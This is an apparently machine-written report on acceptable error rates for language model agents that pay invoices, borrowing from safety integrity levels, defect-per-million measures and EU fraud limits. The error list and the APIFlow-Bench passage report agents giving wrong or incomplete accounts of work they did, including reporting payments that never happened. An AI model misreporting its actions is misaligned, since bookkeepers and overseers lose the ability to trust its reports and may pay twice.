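# What per-transaction error rates language model agents should meet before they handle money

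## Transactions, errors and the terms used to count them

A language model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it place orders, move money or commit a buyer to a purchase. Restaurants use such agents to take orders, and finance departments use them to handle supplier invoices. A transaction is one complete order, purchase or payment, from the request to the payment or commitment. Agents, like people, get some transactions wrong, and a firm that gives an agent access to its money has to decide how many wrong transactions it can accept. It first has to define what counts as wrong and choose the total to divide the number of wrong transactions by. Most of the terms for this come from reliability engineering, which estimates how often equipment and software fail.

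*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes four levels of agent autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent recommends and people act. At the second, the agent carries out types of transaction that people have approved in advance, within strict limits, and people decide on exceptions. At the third, a delegated agent transacts broadly within a policy, and people review its work from time to time. At the highest, people set goals and constraints, and nobody oversees individual transactions.

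In October 2026 Visa and the billing companies BILL and Billtrust announced a pilot in which agents start and complete business invoice payments without human authentication, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). The pilot covers invoices that have already been approved, which the agents pay through the suppliers' own payment portals (Bramwell, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, 2026).

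### One supplier payment from request to settlement

Suppose a packaging supplier emails a café chain an invoice for $4,200. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes how an agent might handle the early steps, using the example of its invoice agent in the accounting program Business Central. The agent watches a mailbox, imports the PDF and uses text recognition to extract the invoice details. It looks for the supplier in the company's records and asks a person for help if it isn't confident of a match. It then drafts the invoice entry, based partly on earlier invoices from the same supplier, and a person can confirm or change the draft before it becomes a purchase invoice. Microsoft's agent stops at that point and does not make the payment.

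BILL's agent starts at roughly that point. It holds tokenised credentials, which stand in for the customer's payment details, and directions on what to pay and how. To pay, an agent issues a tool call, which is a structured instruction containing a payee, an amount and a date that ordinary software carries out. The payment reaches settlement when the supplier receives the money. A mistake found before the tool call is a wrong entry in a draft and takes a minute to fix, but after settlement somebody has to get the money back.

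The café chain's payment can go wrong in at least seven ways:

- The agent books the wrong item, such as large cups when the chain bought small ones.
- It pays the wrong amount, because it read $4,200 as $42,000 or overlooked a credit note.
- It pays the wrong company, perhaps one with a similar name.
- It pays at the wrong time: before the goods arrive, or after the due date.
- It pays twice.
- It buys or pays for something that nobody authorised.
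- It reports a payment that never happened.

Agents can make duplicate payments for a reason that does not apply to conventional software. If a bank's reply is lost, the sender cannot tell whether the payment went through and may send it again. Conventional software attaches a unique key to each request, and the bank discards a second copy with the same key. But an agent's model rewrites the request when it retries, and Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a key derived from the first version may not match the second.

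Agents also make the reverse reporting error, completing a task correctly and then reporting it wrongly. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long chains of calls to simulated business software. It counted 219 failed runs on chains of 20 subtasks, excluding task families that no model could pass. In 169 of those runs, the agent left the software in the correct final state but gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Two of the simulated environments produced 167 of the 169, so the proportion may not carry over to other work. This error can still do harm in a finance department, because a bookkeeper who believes that a payment failed may send it again.

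The New York State Senate's *Erroneous Payment Orders*, a section of the state's commercial code, already covers some of the errors on the list: payment to an unintended recipient, payment of more than the sender intended, and accidental duplicates. It applies where the sender used a security procedure for detecting errors. If the sender followed the procedure and the bank would have caught the error by following it too, the sender owes nothing for a misdirected or duplicate payment and only the intended amount for an overpayment. The bank must then try to recover the money from the recipient. The sender must take ordinary care to spot the error and report it within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after the bank's notice. A bank that did follow the procedure keeps its claim on the sender under this section, so the café chain bears the loss if its agent sends a well-formed order to the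 wrong company and the procedure does not catch it.

In this report, an error is a transaction that departs from what the buyer asked for and authorised. Dependability engineers use the word more narrowly. In the usage that Wang and colleagues follow, a fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a breach of the service the system should provide. A finance department's "payment error" is a failure in those terms. This report's definition includes authorisation because a correct result can come from an unacceptable act. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accordingly count unauthorised actions and policy violations as failures, along with wrong outcomes.

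### Raw and residual error rates

The raw error rate is the share of transactions the model gets wrong before any checks or human review. The residual error rate is the share still wrong afterward. A fixed check is program code outside the model that holds any transaction that breaks a stated rule. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices and gets 20 wrong. A fixed check stops 12, a reviewer catches another five, and three wrong payments settle. The raw error rate is 2% and the residual error rate is 0.3%.

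A limit on acceptable error applies to the residual rate, because those three payments lose the firm money or a supplier's goodwill. The raw rate determines how much work the checks and the reviewer must do. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues more generally that a requirement on a model inside a larger system has to follow from the requirement on the whole system, including its safeguards and recovery.

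Escalation, in which the agent passes a transaction to a person before it completes, needs its own counting rule. Pan and colleagues would score escalation as reliable behaviour when the agent detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. That seems right for a single invoice, but an agent that escalated every invoice would then look perfect without completing any of them. A residual error rate is therefore informative only alongside the intervention rate, the share of transactions in which a person steps in, whether or not the agent asked.

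Reliability is also narrower than safety or security. In Zhao's terms, reliability concerns sustained performance of the required service under stated conditions, safety concerns freedom from intolerable harm, and security concerns protection against threats. An agent that freezes all payments for a day is unreliable, though it may be safe. For money, the distinction matters most in cases of fraud. If a criminal sends the café chain forged invoices with the criminal's bank details, they can study which ones get through and send more of those, so a low error rate on honest invoices does not limit the loss from forged ones. Microsoft recommends that firms keep the agent's mailbox internal, so that employees see suppliers' invoices first and can spot possible fraud.

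### Severity, the mix of requests, and who judges the outcome

A payment made two days late and a $42,000 payment sent to a stranger are both errors, but a single error rate that combines them will mostly reflect errors like the late payment, which are more common and less costly. A severity class is a group of errors with similar cost and reversibility, and each class has its own error rate limit.

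The error rate also depends on what people ask of the agent. An operational profile is the mix and frequency of requests an agent meets in actual use. Zhao combines it with the outcomes in a formula inherited from software testing, where it gives the probability of failure on demand, a safety engineer's measure. In words: for every possible request, take how often it occurs, multiply by whether the system fails on it, and add up the results. In symbols:

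p = Σₓ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next request is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. This definition of F suits a program that always treats the same input the same way. A language model can handle the same invoice correctly once and wrongly the next time, so for an agent F(x) is better read as the probability that it fails on x.

With invented figures, the same agent at two firms might look like this:

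| Type of invoice | Chance of error | Share at firm A | Share at firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat invoice, known supplier | 0.5% | 80% | 40% |
| Invoice with a credit or part delivery | 2% | 15% | 30% |
| First invoice from a new supplier | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Overall error rate | | 1.2% | 3.8% |

The agent is the same at both firms, but firm B sees three times as many errors. At firm A, new suppliers send one invoice in twenty and account for over 40% of the errors. The spread in the middle column is plausible. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another, so its inferred reliability shifted substantially with the assumed mix of the two.

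A profile can also be too coarse. The table counts an invoice as one type whether it arrives as a clear PDF or a crooked scan. Zhao reviews a finding that the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That result does not measure how often users send the bad formats, which an operational profile has to include. Some requests never reach the model. Microsoft's agent skips any email with more than ten attachments, and a firm that counts only processed invoices will miss the late payments that result from the skipped ones.

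Someone or something must then decide whether each transaction was correct. This procedure is called the oracle, and it can be wrong. A bank confirmation shows that money moved, but not whether it should have. Comparing the payment with the purchase order gives stronger evidence, but Microsoft lists purchase order matching among the features its agent does not support, so a firm would have to do it separately. Complaints take the least effort to collect, but they are probably the most misleading oracle for payments, because an overpaid supplier has less reason to complain than an underpaid one.

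### Why the unit matters

A 1% error rate means little without a stated unit. A firm could count errors per tool call, per invoice line, per invoice or per working day. Zhao draws the same contrast for customer service, where the unit might be one reply or a whole billing dispute with several turns. Pan and colleagues add that a rate cannot be calculated from a list of incidents without a record of exposure, such as the number of tool calls or hours of operation.

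Converting an error rate from a small unit to a large one usually starts with a simple model. If a workflow has m steps that must all succeed, and each fails independently with probability p, the workflow succeeds with probability (1 − p)^m. At 99% accuracy per step, a ten-step transaction succeeds 90.4% of the time (0.99^10), so almost one in ten goes wrong. Wang and colleagues calculate that the success rate falls below one half at 69 steps. For 99% of ten-step transactions to succeed, each step may fail only about once in a thousand times. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic, which is that once accuracy per step is high, a small further gain allows much longer tasks. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases the length at which about half of workflows succeed from 69 steps to 693.

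Real agents break the independence assumption in two ways. They sometimes notice and repair a mistake, which the formula does not allow for, and they do worse after a mistake. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy dropped after researchers planted wrong outputs in its history. Wang and colleagues also use made-up rates to show how much recovery matters. In their example, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. With no recovery, about 10% of runs complete 100 steps without an irreversible error. If the agent corrects an error with probability 25% per step, about 60% do.

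Wan and colleagues tested the formula directly. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of their subtasks individually, which predicts about 35% success on a chain of 20, but its actual success rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate subtask in a chain. The researchers attribute the rest to correlation: a model that succeeds in the early parts of an environment tends to succeed in the later parts, so failures cluster in the same runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. It instead describes a pattern that a high average can obscure, in which most runs go well and some go badly wrong for reasons that researchers cannot yet predict.

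Compared with independent errors at the same rate, correlated errors make a chain of steps more likely to finish without a mistake, but they also make two safeguards more likely to fail together. If two agents each misread 2% of invoices independently, both misread the same one in 0.04% of cases. If both run on the same model and misread the same smudged scans, the figure could be close to 2%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Pan and colleagues warn that it rules out simply multiplying the reliabilities of agents that share a model. One wrong bank account in the supplier records has a similar effect over time, since every later payment to that supplier repeats the error. It is therefore safest to set the limit on an error rate measured directly over whole transactions, not one calculated from step accuracy.

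### Benchmark scores and operational error rates

A benchmark runs a model on a fixed set of tasks and reports the share it passes. Zhao's objection to calling the share it fails an error rate starts from the purpose of the test. Debug testing looks for faults and deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases, while acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and estimates how often it would fail. Many benchmarks are closer to debug testing.

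An old study of IBM software by Adams shows that the number of faults in a program can be a poor guide to how often it fails. About a third of the faults he examined would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

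APIFlow-Bench is similar by design. Every task starts with something already broken, such as an expired login, whereas Business Standard describes the invoices in Visa's pilot as often recurring and predictable. An agent could well do better on those invoices than its benchmark score implies. It could also do worse, because the benchmark's simulated software contains none of the handwriting, odd layouts and half-delivered orders that a real accounts department deals with.

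A reliability claim has to include details that the score leaves out. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support model that answers billing questions. The operator accepts a named version of the service, for a described population of customers, only if the probability of a serious failure per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%, with 95% confidence. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 2.9%, so the service does not pass. The threshold is hypothetical, but the form of the claim is useful because it specifies the unit, the severity, the users and the strength of evidence, and because the claim stops applying when the model, the prompts or the customers change.

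Zhao wrote this for language model services and left a full account of agents to further research. A claim about a payment agent would also have to cover the agent's permissions and the tools it calls, because the error rate can change when a supplier redesigns its payment portal, even if the model stays the same.

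## How safety engineering and manufacturing express acceptable failure rates

Engineers have set limits on failure for decades, and two of their methods look useful for agents that handle money. Designers of chemical plants and railway signals start from a possible accident and work out how reliable the equipment that prevents it must be. Manufacturers count defective parts per million and set a maximum for their suppliers. A finance department could set either kind of limit, but both depend on assumptions about how things fail, and some of those assumptions don't hold for agents.

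### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

The central safety standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Committees for cars, railways and process plants have since built their own standards on it. It covers functional safety, which *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines as the safety that active systems achieve by responding to hazardous situations. A typical example is a sensor, a controller and a valve that together shut a tank's inlet when the pressure gets too high.

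The work starts with a list of what can go wrong. In a common method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study), specialists go through a design section by section and apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to everything that flows through it. Lundteigen notes that the method also suits flows of data and sequences of work. It would fit the café chain's invoices, where "more" suggests an overpayment, "other than" the wrong company, and "early" a payment before the goods arrive.

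The team then decides how often it can tolerate each event. Offshore oil and gas companies often accept the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. For a single event that could cause such a loss, the limit is typically ten times stricter. British practice adds a zone between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, where a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Lundteigen concedes that these thresholds are hard to set, because any threshold implies that some deaths are acceptable. Setting a limit for payments is easier, because a firm can measure both the loss and the cost of prevention in money.

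Dividing the expected frequency by the tolerable one gives the required risk reduction. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a tank would exceed its design pressure once every five years without protection, and the company tolerates this once in 10,000 years:

risk reduction factor = (1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000

A single protective function could therefore fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0005. Two functions could also share the job, one failing at most once in 100 demands and the other at most once in 20, if a fault in one does not affect the other.

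A protective function can have a fairly high failure rate if other safeguards also reduce the risk. In another of Lundteigen's examples, the existing safeguards allow an explosion about once in 833 years, but the target is once in 10,000 years. Adding a function that fails on one demand in 20 raises the expected interval to 16,667 years.

The last step converts the required figure into a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands. Lundteigen gives the following limits, to which the last column adds a conversion into years:

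| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at that hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

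The per-demand column is for low-demand functions, which have to act less than once a year on average. The per-hour column is for high-demand functions, which act once a year or more, and for continuous ones, which work as part of normal operation. The two columns roughly agree at the boundary of one demand a year, where a function that fails on one demand in ten fails about once every ten years, close to the 11-year limit for SIL 1.

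IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, limits the SIL scale at both ends. Its lowest failure limits, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Some industries consider even SIL 4 unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, although railway signalling relies on it. The draft also excludes any system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own with performance weaker than SIL 1.

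A SIL also determines how people must design and check the equipment, partly because a PFD calculation does not capture every kind of failure. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can estimate, but a design mistake in software causes what the standard calls a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and recurs until somebody changes the design or the process behind it. The IEC accepts in the draft that nobody can, in general, put a probability on systematic failures, and it allows a developer to claim the target figure after meeting all of the standard's requirements. For software, then, a SIL largely reflects how carefully people specified, wrote and tested the program, and a firm should not read it as a measured failure rate.

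### The agent creates the demands and the fixed check has the PFD

A SIL applies to a single protective function, not to the tank or the control system that runs it from day to day. Lundteigen separates the protective function from the control system because a control system malfunction is one of the events that can trigger the protective function.

In the café chain's accounts department, the agent takes the place of the control system. Each wrong payment it tries to make is a demand on the fixed check. The check has a PFD, and the agent has a raw error rate. For one kind of error and one check, the two multiply:

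residual error rate = raw error rate × PFD of the check

If an agent addresses one payment in 500 to the wrong bank account, and a check against the approved supplier list misses one in 100 of those errors, one payment in 50,000 goes to the wrong account. The firm could reach the same rate with an agent that gets one payment in 50 wrong and a check that misses one error in 1,000, which would probably be cheaper than improving the model.

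In layers of protection analysis, a method for estimating the combined effect of several safeguards, safety engineers assume that the ordinary control system fails to stop a developing event at least one time in ten. If the control system caused the event, they give it no credit for stopping it. By that rule, an agent would get no credit for rereading its own payment instruction before sending it. The rule underestimates agents, since they do sometimes catch their own mistakes, but it stops a firm from relying on a model to find its own errors.

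The earlier example of 1,000 invoices shows how demanding even SIL 1 is. The agent got 20 wrong and the fixed check stopped 12, so the check missed 40%. Even after the reviewer caught five more, 15% of the errors got through, which is above the SIL 1 per-demand limit of 10%.

A safety engineer would question that 40%, however, because code that compares an amount with a limit rarely gets the comparison wrong. The eight errors more likely passed because no rule covered them. For example, a payment for large cups when the chain ordered small ones can have the right supplier, a plausible amount and a valid account number. Making the existing rules more reliable would not stop such an error, because the list of protective functions has none that covers it. A firm that quotes a PFD for a check therefore has to name the error the check is meant to stop.

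### Two hundred errors a month

Suppose an agent makes 200 errors a month of a kind that its check should catch. The check then faces 2,400 demands a year, which puts it far into high-demand mode. The per-demand column does not formally apply, and using it gives a very misleading result.

A check that misses one error in 200 has a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2 in the per-demand column. At 2,400 demands a year, it lets through 12 wrong payments, or about 0.0014 per hour, which is 137 times the weakest rate allowed for SIL 1. To reach SIL 1 in the per-hour column, the check could miss only about one error in 27,000. The standard does not support advertising a payment check as "SIL 2" based on the per-demand column.

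There are two measures because protective equipment often breaks and stays broken until somebody notices. If a valve has to act only once in several years, a routine test will often reveal a fault before anyone needs the valve. Its PFD is then roughly the share of time it spends broken, which engineers approximate as the rate of breakdowns multiplied by half the interval between tests. More frequent testing therefore lowers the PFD even if the valve breaks just as often. If equipment has to act every few hours, a test is unlikely to reveal a fault before the next demand. As Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains, the rate of dangerous failures per hour is then equivalent to the rate of hazardous events.

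A fixed check can break in the same way, for example when a software update switches off a rule. With 200 errors a month, about 46 wrong payments would go through if nobody noticed for a week. The per-hour measure would count this as one dangerous failure. That is reasonable for a tank, which can explode only once, but a payment system keeps losing money until somebody repairs the check. The per-hour figure is therefore incomplete without the number of wrong payments that each breakdown lets through.

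If a firm ran the agent with no check at all, the agent would itself be the protective function, and the per-hour column would apply to its mistakes. Lundteigen includes control functions within functional safety if safety depends on their continuous operation, as in many railway signalling systems. At 1,000 payments a month, SIL 1 would allow about one wrong payment in 137,000.

### What the standard covers: money and AI

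IEC 61508 is mainly about protecting people and the environment. In the draft third edition, the IEC recognises that failures can also have serious economic consequences and lets designers use the standard for systems that protect equipment or product. A companion standard for process plants, IEC 61511-3, has a section on choosing a safety integrity level when a failure would cause loss of assets (IEC, 2016). A payment to the wrong company damages neither equipment nor product, so a firm can borrow the method but would struggle to claim that its payment check complies.

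Lundteigen reads the current edition, from 2010, as not permitting AI in safety functions. Engineers can compare a conventional program's code with its written specification, but a trained model's specification is implicit in its training data, and nobody can review its behaviour line by line. These objections concern AI inside the protective function, so they do not rule out an agent outside it, with ordinary code checking its payments.

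The most detailed guidance so far is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the international standards bodies published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical adoption of it. It divides AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review it using existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
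- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

Deep learning models are "more likely" to be class II or III, so a language model should fall into one of those two, depending on whether anybody can verify the properties that the job needs. Class III seems the safer assumption for a general-purpose model that a firm rents over the internet, with no access to its training data and no control over its updates.

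The report also grades how close the AI is to the safety function, from level A, where it is part of the running safety system, to level D, where designers have isolated it so that it has no effect on the safety function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, for example by raising or lowering the rate of demands on a safety system. An invoice agent whose output goes through a fixed check fits level C, because its mistakes place demands on that check.

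According to the report, no adequate set of methods for class III technology at levels A to C was known when the report was published. Existing safety methods suffice for every class only at level D. To argue for level D, a firm would have to show that nothing the agent did could weaken the check. The firm could keep the rules and the supplier list where the agent cannot edit them, and design the check on the assumption that every payment is wrong. That design is sensible for payments even if no one applies the standard.

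The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring AI only partly into the main standard. The February 2025 draft of Part 1 applies to class I software, and to class II software when used with another specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft extends the SIL concept only to the hardware that runs the software. A firm could obtain a SIL for the hardware running a class III model, but that SIL would provide no evidence about the payments the model makes. The draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear. In the scope published by the British standards body BSI, one garbled sentence lists all three classes but leaves unclear what applies to classes II and III.

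The new edition is not yet in force. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the project listing for Part 1, shows it as still in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The final wording on AI could differ from the 2025 draft.

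TS 22440 is also incomplete. Its third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The first part, on requirements, looks more relevant to payments. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes that part's scope as including the use of conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI, as when an agent's payments must pass a fixed check.

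There is still a reasonable case for borrowing from IEC 61508. Under its method, a firm starts from the loss and decides which safeguard prevents each kind of error. The standard also grew out of efforts to use a technology that engineers distrusted. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, Lundteigen recounts, many specialists objected that software was less transparent than electrical relays and could hide faults for years. The industry responded with rules for using software safely, which became the 1998 standard. The parallel with AI is limited because engineers could at least specify and read the software.

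The objections are more to the numbers than to the method. The SIL bands come from accidents that kill people, and there is no reason to think a factor of ten is the right step between levels for duplicate invoices. Fraud is also a problem, because the draft requires designers to consider malicious actions in the hazard analysis but leaves the defences to other standards. A PFD measured on honest mistakes does not limit losses from fraud, and neither does an error rate measured on honest invoices. A firm can safely borrow the separation of agent and check and the arithmetic of risk reduction, but it has little reason to assign a SIL to an invoice system.

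### Defects per million opportunities

Manufacturers face a problem that looks closer to invoice processing: thousands of similar items, a small share of them wrong, and a customer who will tolerate a few. One common measure is defects per million opportunities (DPMO):

DPMO = defects ÷ (units × opportunities per unit) × 1,000,000

An opportunity is one chance for a unit to be defective. Suppose the café chain's agent handles 1,000 invoices with 20 errors, and the chain counts five opportunities on each: payee, amount, date, item and authorisation. That gives 20 ÷ 5,000 × 1,000,000, or 4,000 DPMO. If the chain instead counts 20 opportunities per invoice, by treating each line and tax code separately, the figure falls to 1,000 even though the same 20 payments are wrong. DPMO helps a factory compare a simple bracket with a complicated circuit board, but it is easy to meet a DPMO limit by adding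 opportunities that seldom go wrong.

The best-known DPMO figure is 3.4, the target of Six Sigma, a quality programme that Motorola developed in the 1980s. Sigma is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. Suppose a factory makes lids for the café's cups with an average diameter of 90 mm and a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, and a lid fits if it is within 0.3 mm of the average. Each limit is then six standard deviations from the average. If the diameters follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, about two lids in a billion won't fit.

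That is far fewer than 3.4 per million. The difference comes from an allowance for drift. Moulds wear and materials vary, so the average moves over months in a way that a short production run does not reveal. Six Sigma assumes that the average can move 1.5 standard deviations toward one of the limits. For the lids that is 0.075 mm, which leaves 4.5 standard deviations on the nearer side:

P(Z > 6 − 1.5) = P(Z > 4.5) ≈ 0.0000034

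Z is the distance from the average in standard deviations, and the farther limit adds almost nothing. The allowance matters at every level of the scale:

| Distance from average to limit | Defects per million, no drift | Defects per million, 1.5-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 2,700 | 66,800 |
| 4 sigma | 63 | 6,210 |
| 5 sigma | 0.6 | 233 |
| 6 sigma | 0.002 | 3.4 |

The 1.5-sigma allowance for drift is a rule of thumb. A well-controlled process may drift less and a neglected one more, and a different allowance would have produced a figure other than 3.4 defects per million. The 3.4 figure also does not account for the cost of a defect, so it is not a reason to allow 3.4 wrong payments per million or to forbid more.

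Supply contracts often use a simpler measure, defective parts per million delivered. Carmakers commonly set suppliers targets in the tens of parts per million or lower. The customer counts each defective part once, however many defects it has, and counts only those that the supplier's inspection missed, so the figure closely resembles the residual error rate. It is also harder to manipulate than DPMO, because the buyer counts the defective parts and the denominator is the number of parts delivered.

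### Critical, major and minor defects

Inspectors also grade defects by their consequences. MIL-STD-105, a former US military standard whose civilian successors remain in use, defined a critical defect as one likely to make a product hazardous or, for major military equipment, to prevent it from performing its function. A major defect was likely to cause a failure or materially reduce the product's usefulness. A minor defect had little effect on use. Importers of consumer goods often set limits of zero, 2.5% and 4% for the three grades. Inspectors apply these limits through acceptance sampling, in which they accept or reject a whole shipment based on a sample. A limit of zero therefore requires only that the sample contain no critical defects, and the shipment may still contain some.

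The grades translate easily to a finance department, although each firm would have to draw its own lines:

| Grade | Cup lids | Invoice payments | Common limit for consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Lid comes off and spills hot coffee | Large payment to a stranger who keeps it | None in the sample |
| Major | Lid does not fit the cup | Duplicate payment that a known supplier will refund | 2.5% |
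| Minor | Logo is off-centre | Correct payment booked under the wrong cost code | 4% |

The limits for lids should apply only to lids. A limit of 2.5% allows 25,000 defects per million, hundreds of times more than a typical carmaker's target, partly because a shop can refund a customer for a bad lid, while one bad component can stop an assembly line or lead to a recall. Manufacturers have no universal defect rate that a finance department could adopt, but they tend to set stricter limits where a defect does more damage, as safety engineers do when they plot severity against frequency.

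Grading defects by class can hide how much money a payment error involves. Two lids that come off are about equally bad, but two payments to the wrong company could be for $40 and $400,000, and each would count as one critical defect. An error limit for payments therefore needs class boundaries that include amounts, or a separate limit in money.

### Why sigma levels do not fit model errors

The sigma scale depends on measurements that vary around an average. A factory can measure 50 lids, estimate the average and standard deviation, and use the bell curve to predict how many in a million will be too wide. The prediction is uncertain so far out in the tail, but each good lid provides information, because its diameter shows how close it came to the limit.

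A payment has no measurement comparable to a part's diameter. The agent either chose the right bank account or it did not, and a correct choice does not show how close it came to a wrong one. A firm can still convert any error rate to a sigma level. For example, 20 wrong invoices in 1,000 is about 3.6 sigma with the usual shift. But this only restates the 2% error rate and gives no basis for predicting rarer errors, which is the factory's main use for the bell curve.

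The allowance for drift does not fit language models either, because they do not wear out as moulds do. A model's behaviour can change abruptly when the vendor replaces the model or a supplier adopts a new invoice layout, and no rule of thumb limits the change to 1.5 standard deviations.

Model errors also cluster on particular inputs. If one invoice in 10,000 came from a supplier whose layout the agent always misread, and the agent made no other mistakes, its overall rate would be only 100 errors per million, but its rate for that supplier would be 100%. In this respect, model errors are more like what safety engineering calls systematic failures than like the variation between lids, although a language model also adds some randomness.

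Zhao explains how an error rate for an agent can be meaningful, even though the IEC holds that systematic failures generally have no measurable probability. A fault in a conventional program causes a failure every time a triggering input arrives. The uncertainty is about which inputs are triggers and which inputs will occur. If testers draw requests from the operational profile, the mix of requests expected in use, the share that fail estimates the probability of failure, provided that the draws are independent, the configuration stays fixed and the oracle that judges the results is accurate.

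Those conditions are hard to meet. Zhao warns that dependence can leave 2,000 observations with far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If 2,000 invoices come from 12 suppliers and the layout decides whether the agent succeeds, the firm has closer to 12 independent tests. The two positions mostly apply to different rates. An agent that gets one invoice in 100 wrong soon produces enough failures to count. A firm with 1,000 invoices a month cannot practically measure a rate of one in 100,000. For rates that low, the IEC's reliance on design rules and careful checking looks more realistic.

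Factories have clustered defects too, and their experience with these is the most useful for payments. A chipped mould, for example, marks every lid it makes. Quality engineers use control charts, which plot results over time, to distinguish such a problem from ordinary variation, and then repair the mould. A finance department can do something similar by grouping wrong payments by supplier and invoice layout. It may find that adding a rule for one supplier removes more errors than switching to a better model would.

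The other practice to borrow is counting defective parts per million delivered, with the invoice or payment as the unit and a separate limit for each grade of defect. Even this measure is less practical at the volumes of an ordinary business. A carmaker that receives 200,000 brackets a month under a limit of 50 defects per million expects up to ten bad ones and can see whether the supplier is getting worse. An agent that pays 1,000 invoices a month under the same limit would average at most one wrong payment every 20 months, so a month without errors is almost no evidence that it meets the limit.

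## Error limits that payment systems already enforce

Banks and card networks handle enough payments to measure very low fraud rates. In 2024, about 17 million of the roughly 111 billion payments made with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which uses figures compiled by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. With that much data, regulators can set limits as low as one in 20,000 and act when a provider exceeds them. Most of these limits cover fraud or customer disputes, so they are only partly relevant to an agent that misreads a genuine invoice.

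### The EU's fraud limits for skipping authentication

When a customer pays online in the EU, the payment provider normally has to apply strong customer authentication. The customer proves their identity in two different ways, for example with a password and a registered phone, and the resulting code is valid only for one amount and one payee. A provider may skip this step for payments it judges to be low-risk, but only if its fraud rate is low enough. The limits, known as reference fraud rates, are in an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017):

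| Largest payment that can skip authentication | Limit for remote card payments | Limit for remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Remote card payments are mostly online purchases. In a credit transfer, the payer's bank sends money to another account, as when the café chain pays its packaging supplier.

The limits get stricter as payments get larger, so the expected loss does not grow in proportion to the payment. Multiplying each rate by the largest payment it allows gives a rough figure for the expected fraud on that payment. The results are 13, 15 and 5 cents for cards, and between 1.5 and 2.5 cents for credit transfers.

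The text of the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, defines the rate by value over a rolling 90 days:

fraud rate = value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments of the same type

Both totals include payments with and without authentication, and a fraudulent payment counts even if the provider later recovers the money. The EBA's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* explains that a provider has one rate for all its remote card payments, whatever their size. If a provider handles €500 million of remote card payments in 90 days and €500,000 of that is fraudulent, its rate is 0.10%, so it can skip authentication only for payments up to €100. It cannot lower its rate by leaving out a branch with a lot of fraud, because the EBA requires a single calculation for each legal entity.

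When fraud is measured by value, one fraud of €40,000 counts as much as 1,000 frauds of €40. This avoids the weakness of defect counts, which ignore the amount. However, a few large legitimate payments can keep the fraud rate low even when there are many small frauds.

Besides keeping its fraud rate low, the provider must analyse each payment as it happens and apply authentication if it finds unusual spending, an unusual device, malware, a known fraud pattern or a suspicious location. An agent that shops from a data centre could look unusual in several of these ways, so its payments might need authentication more often than its owner's.

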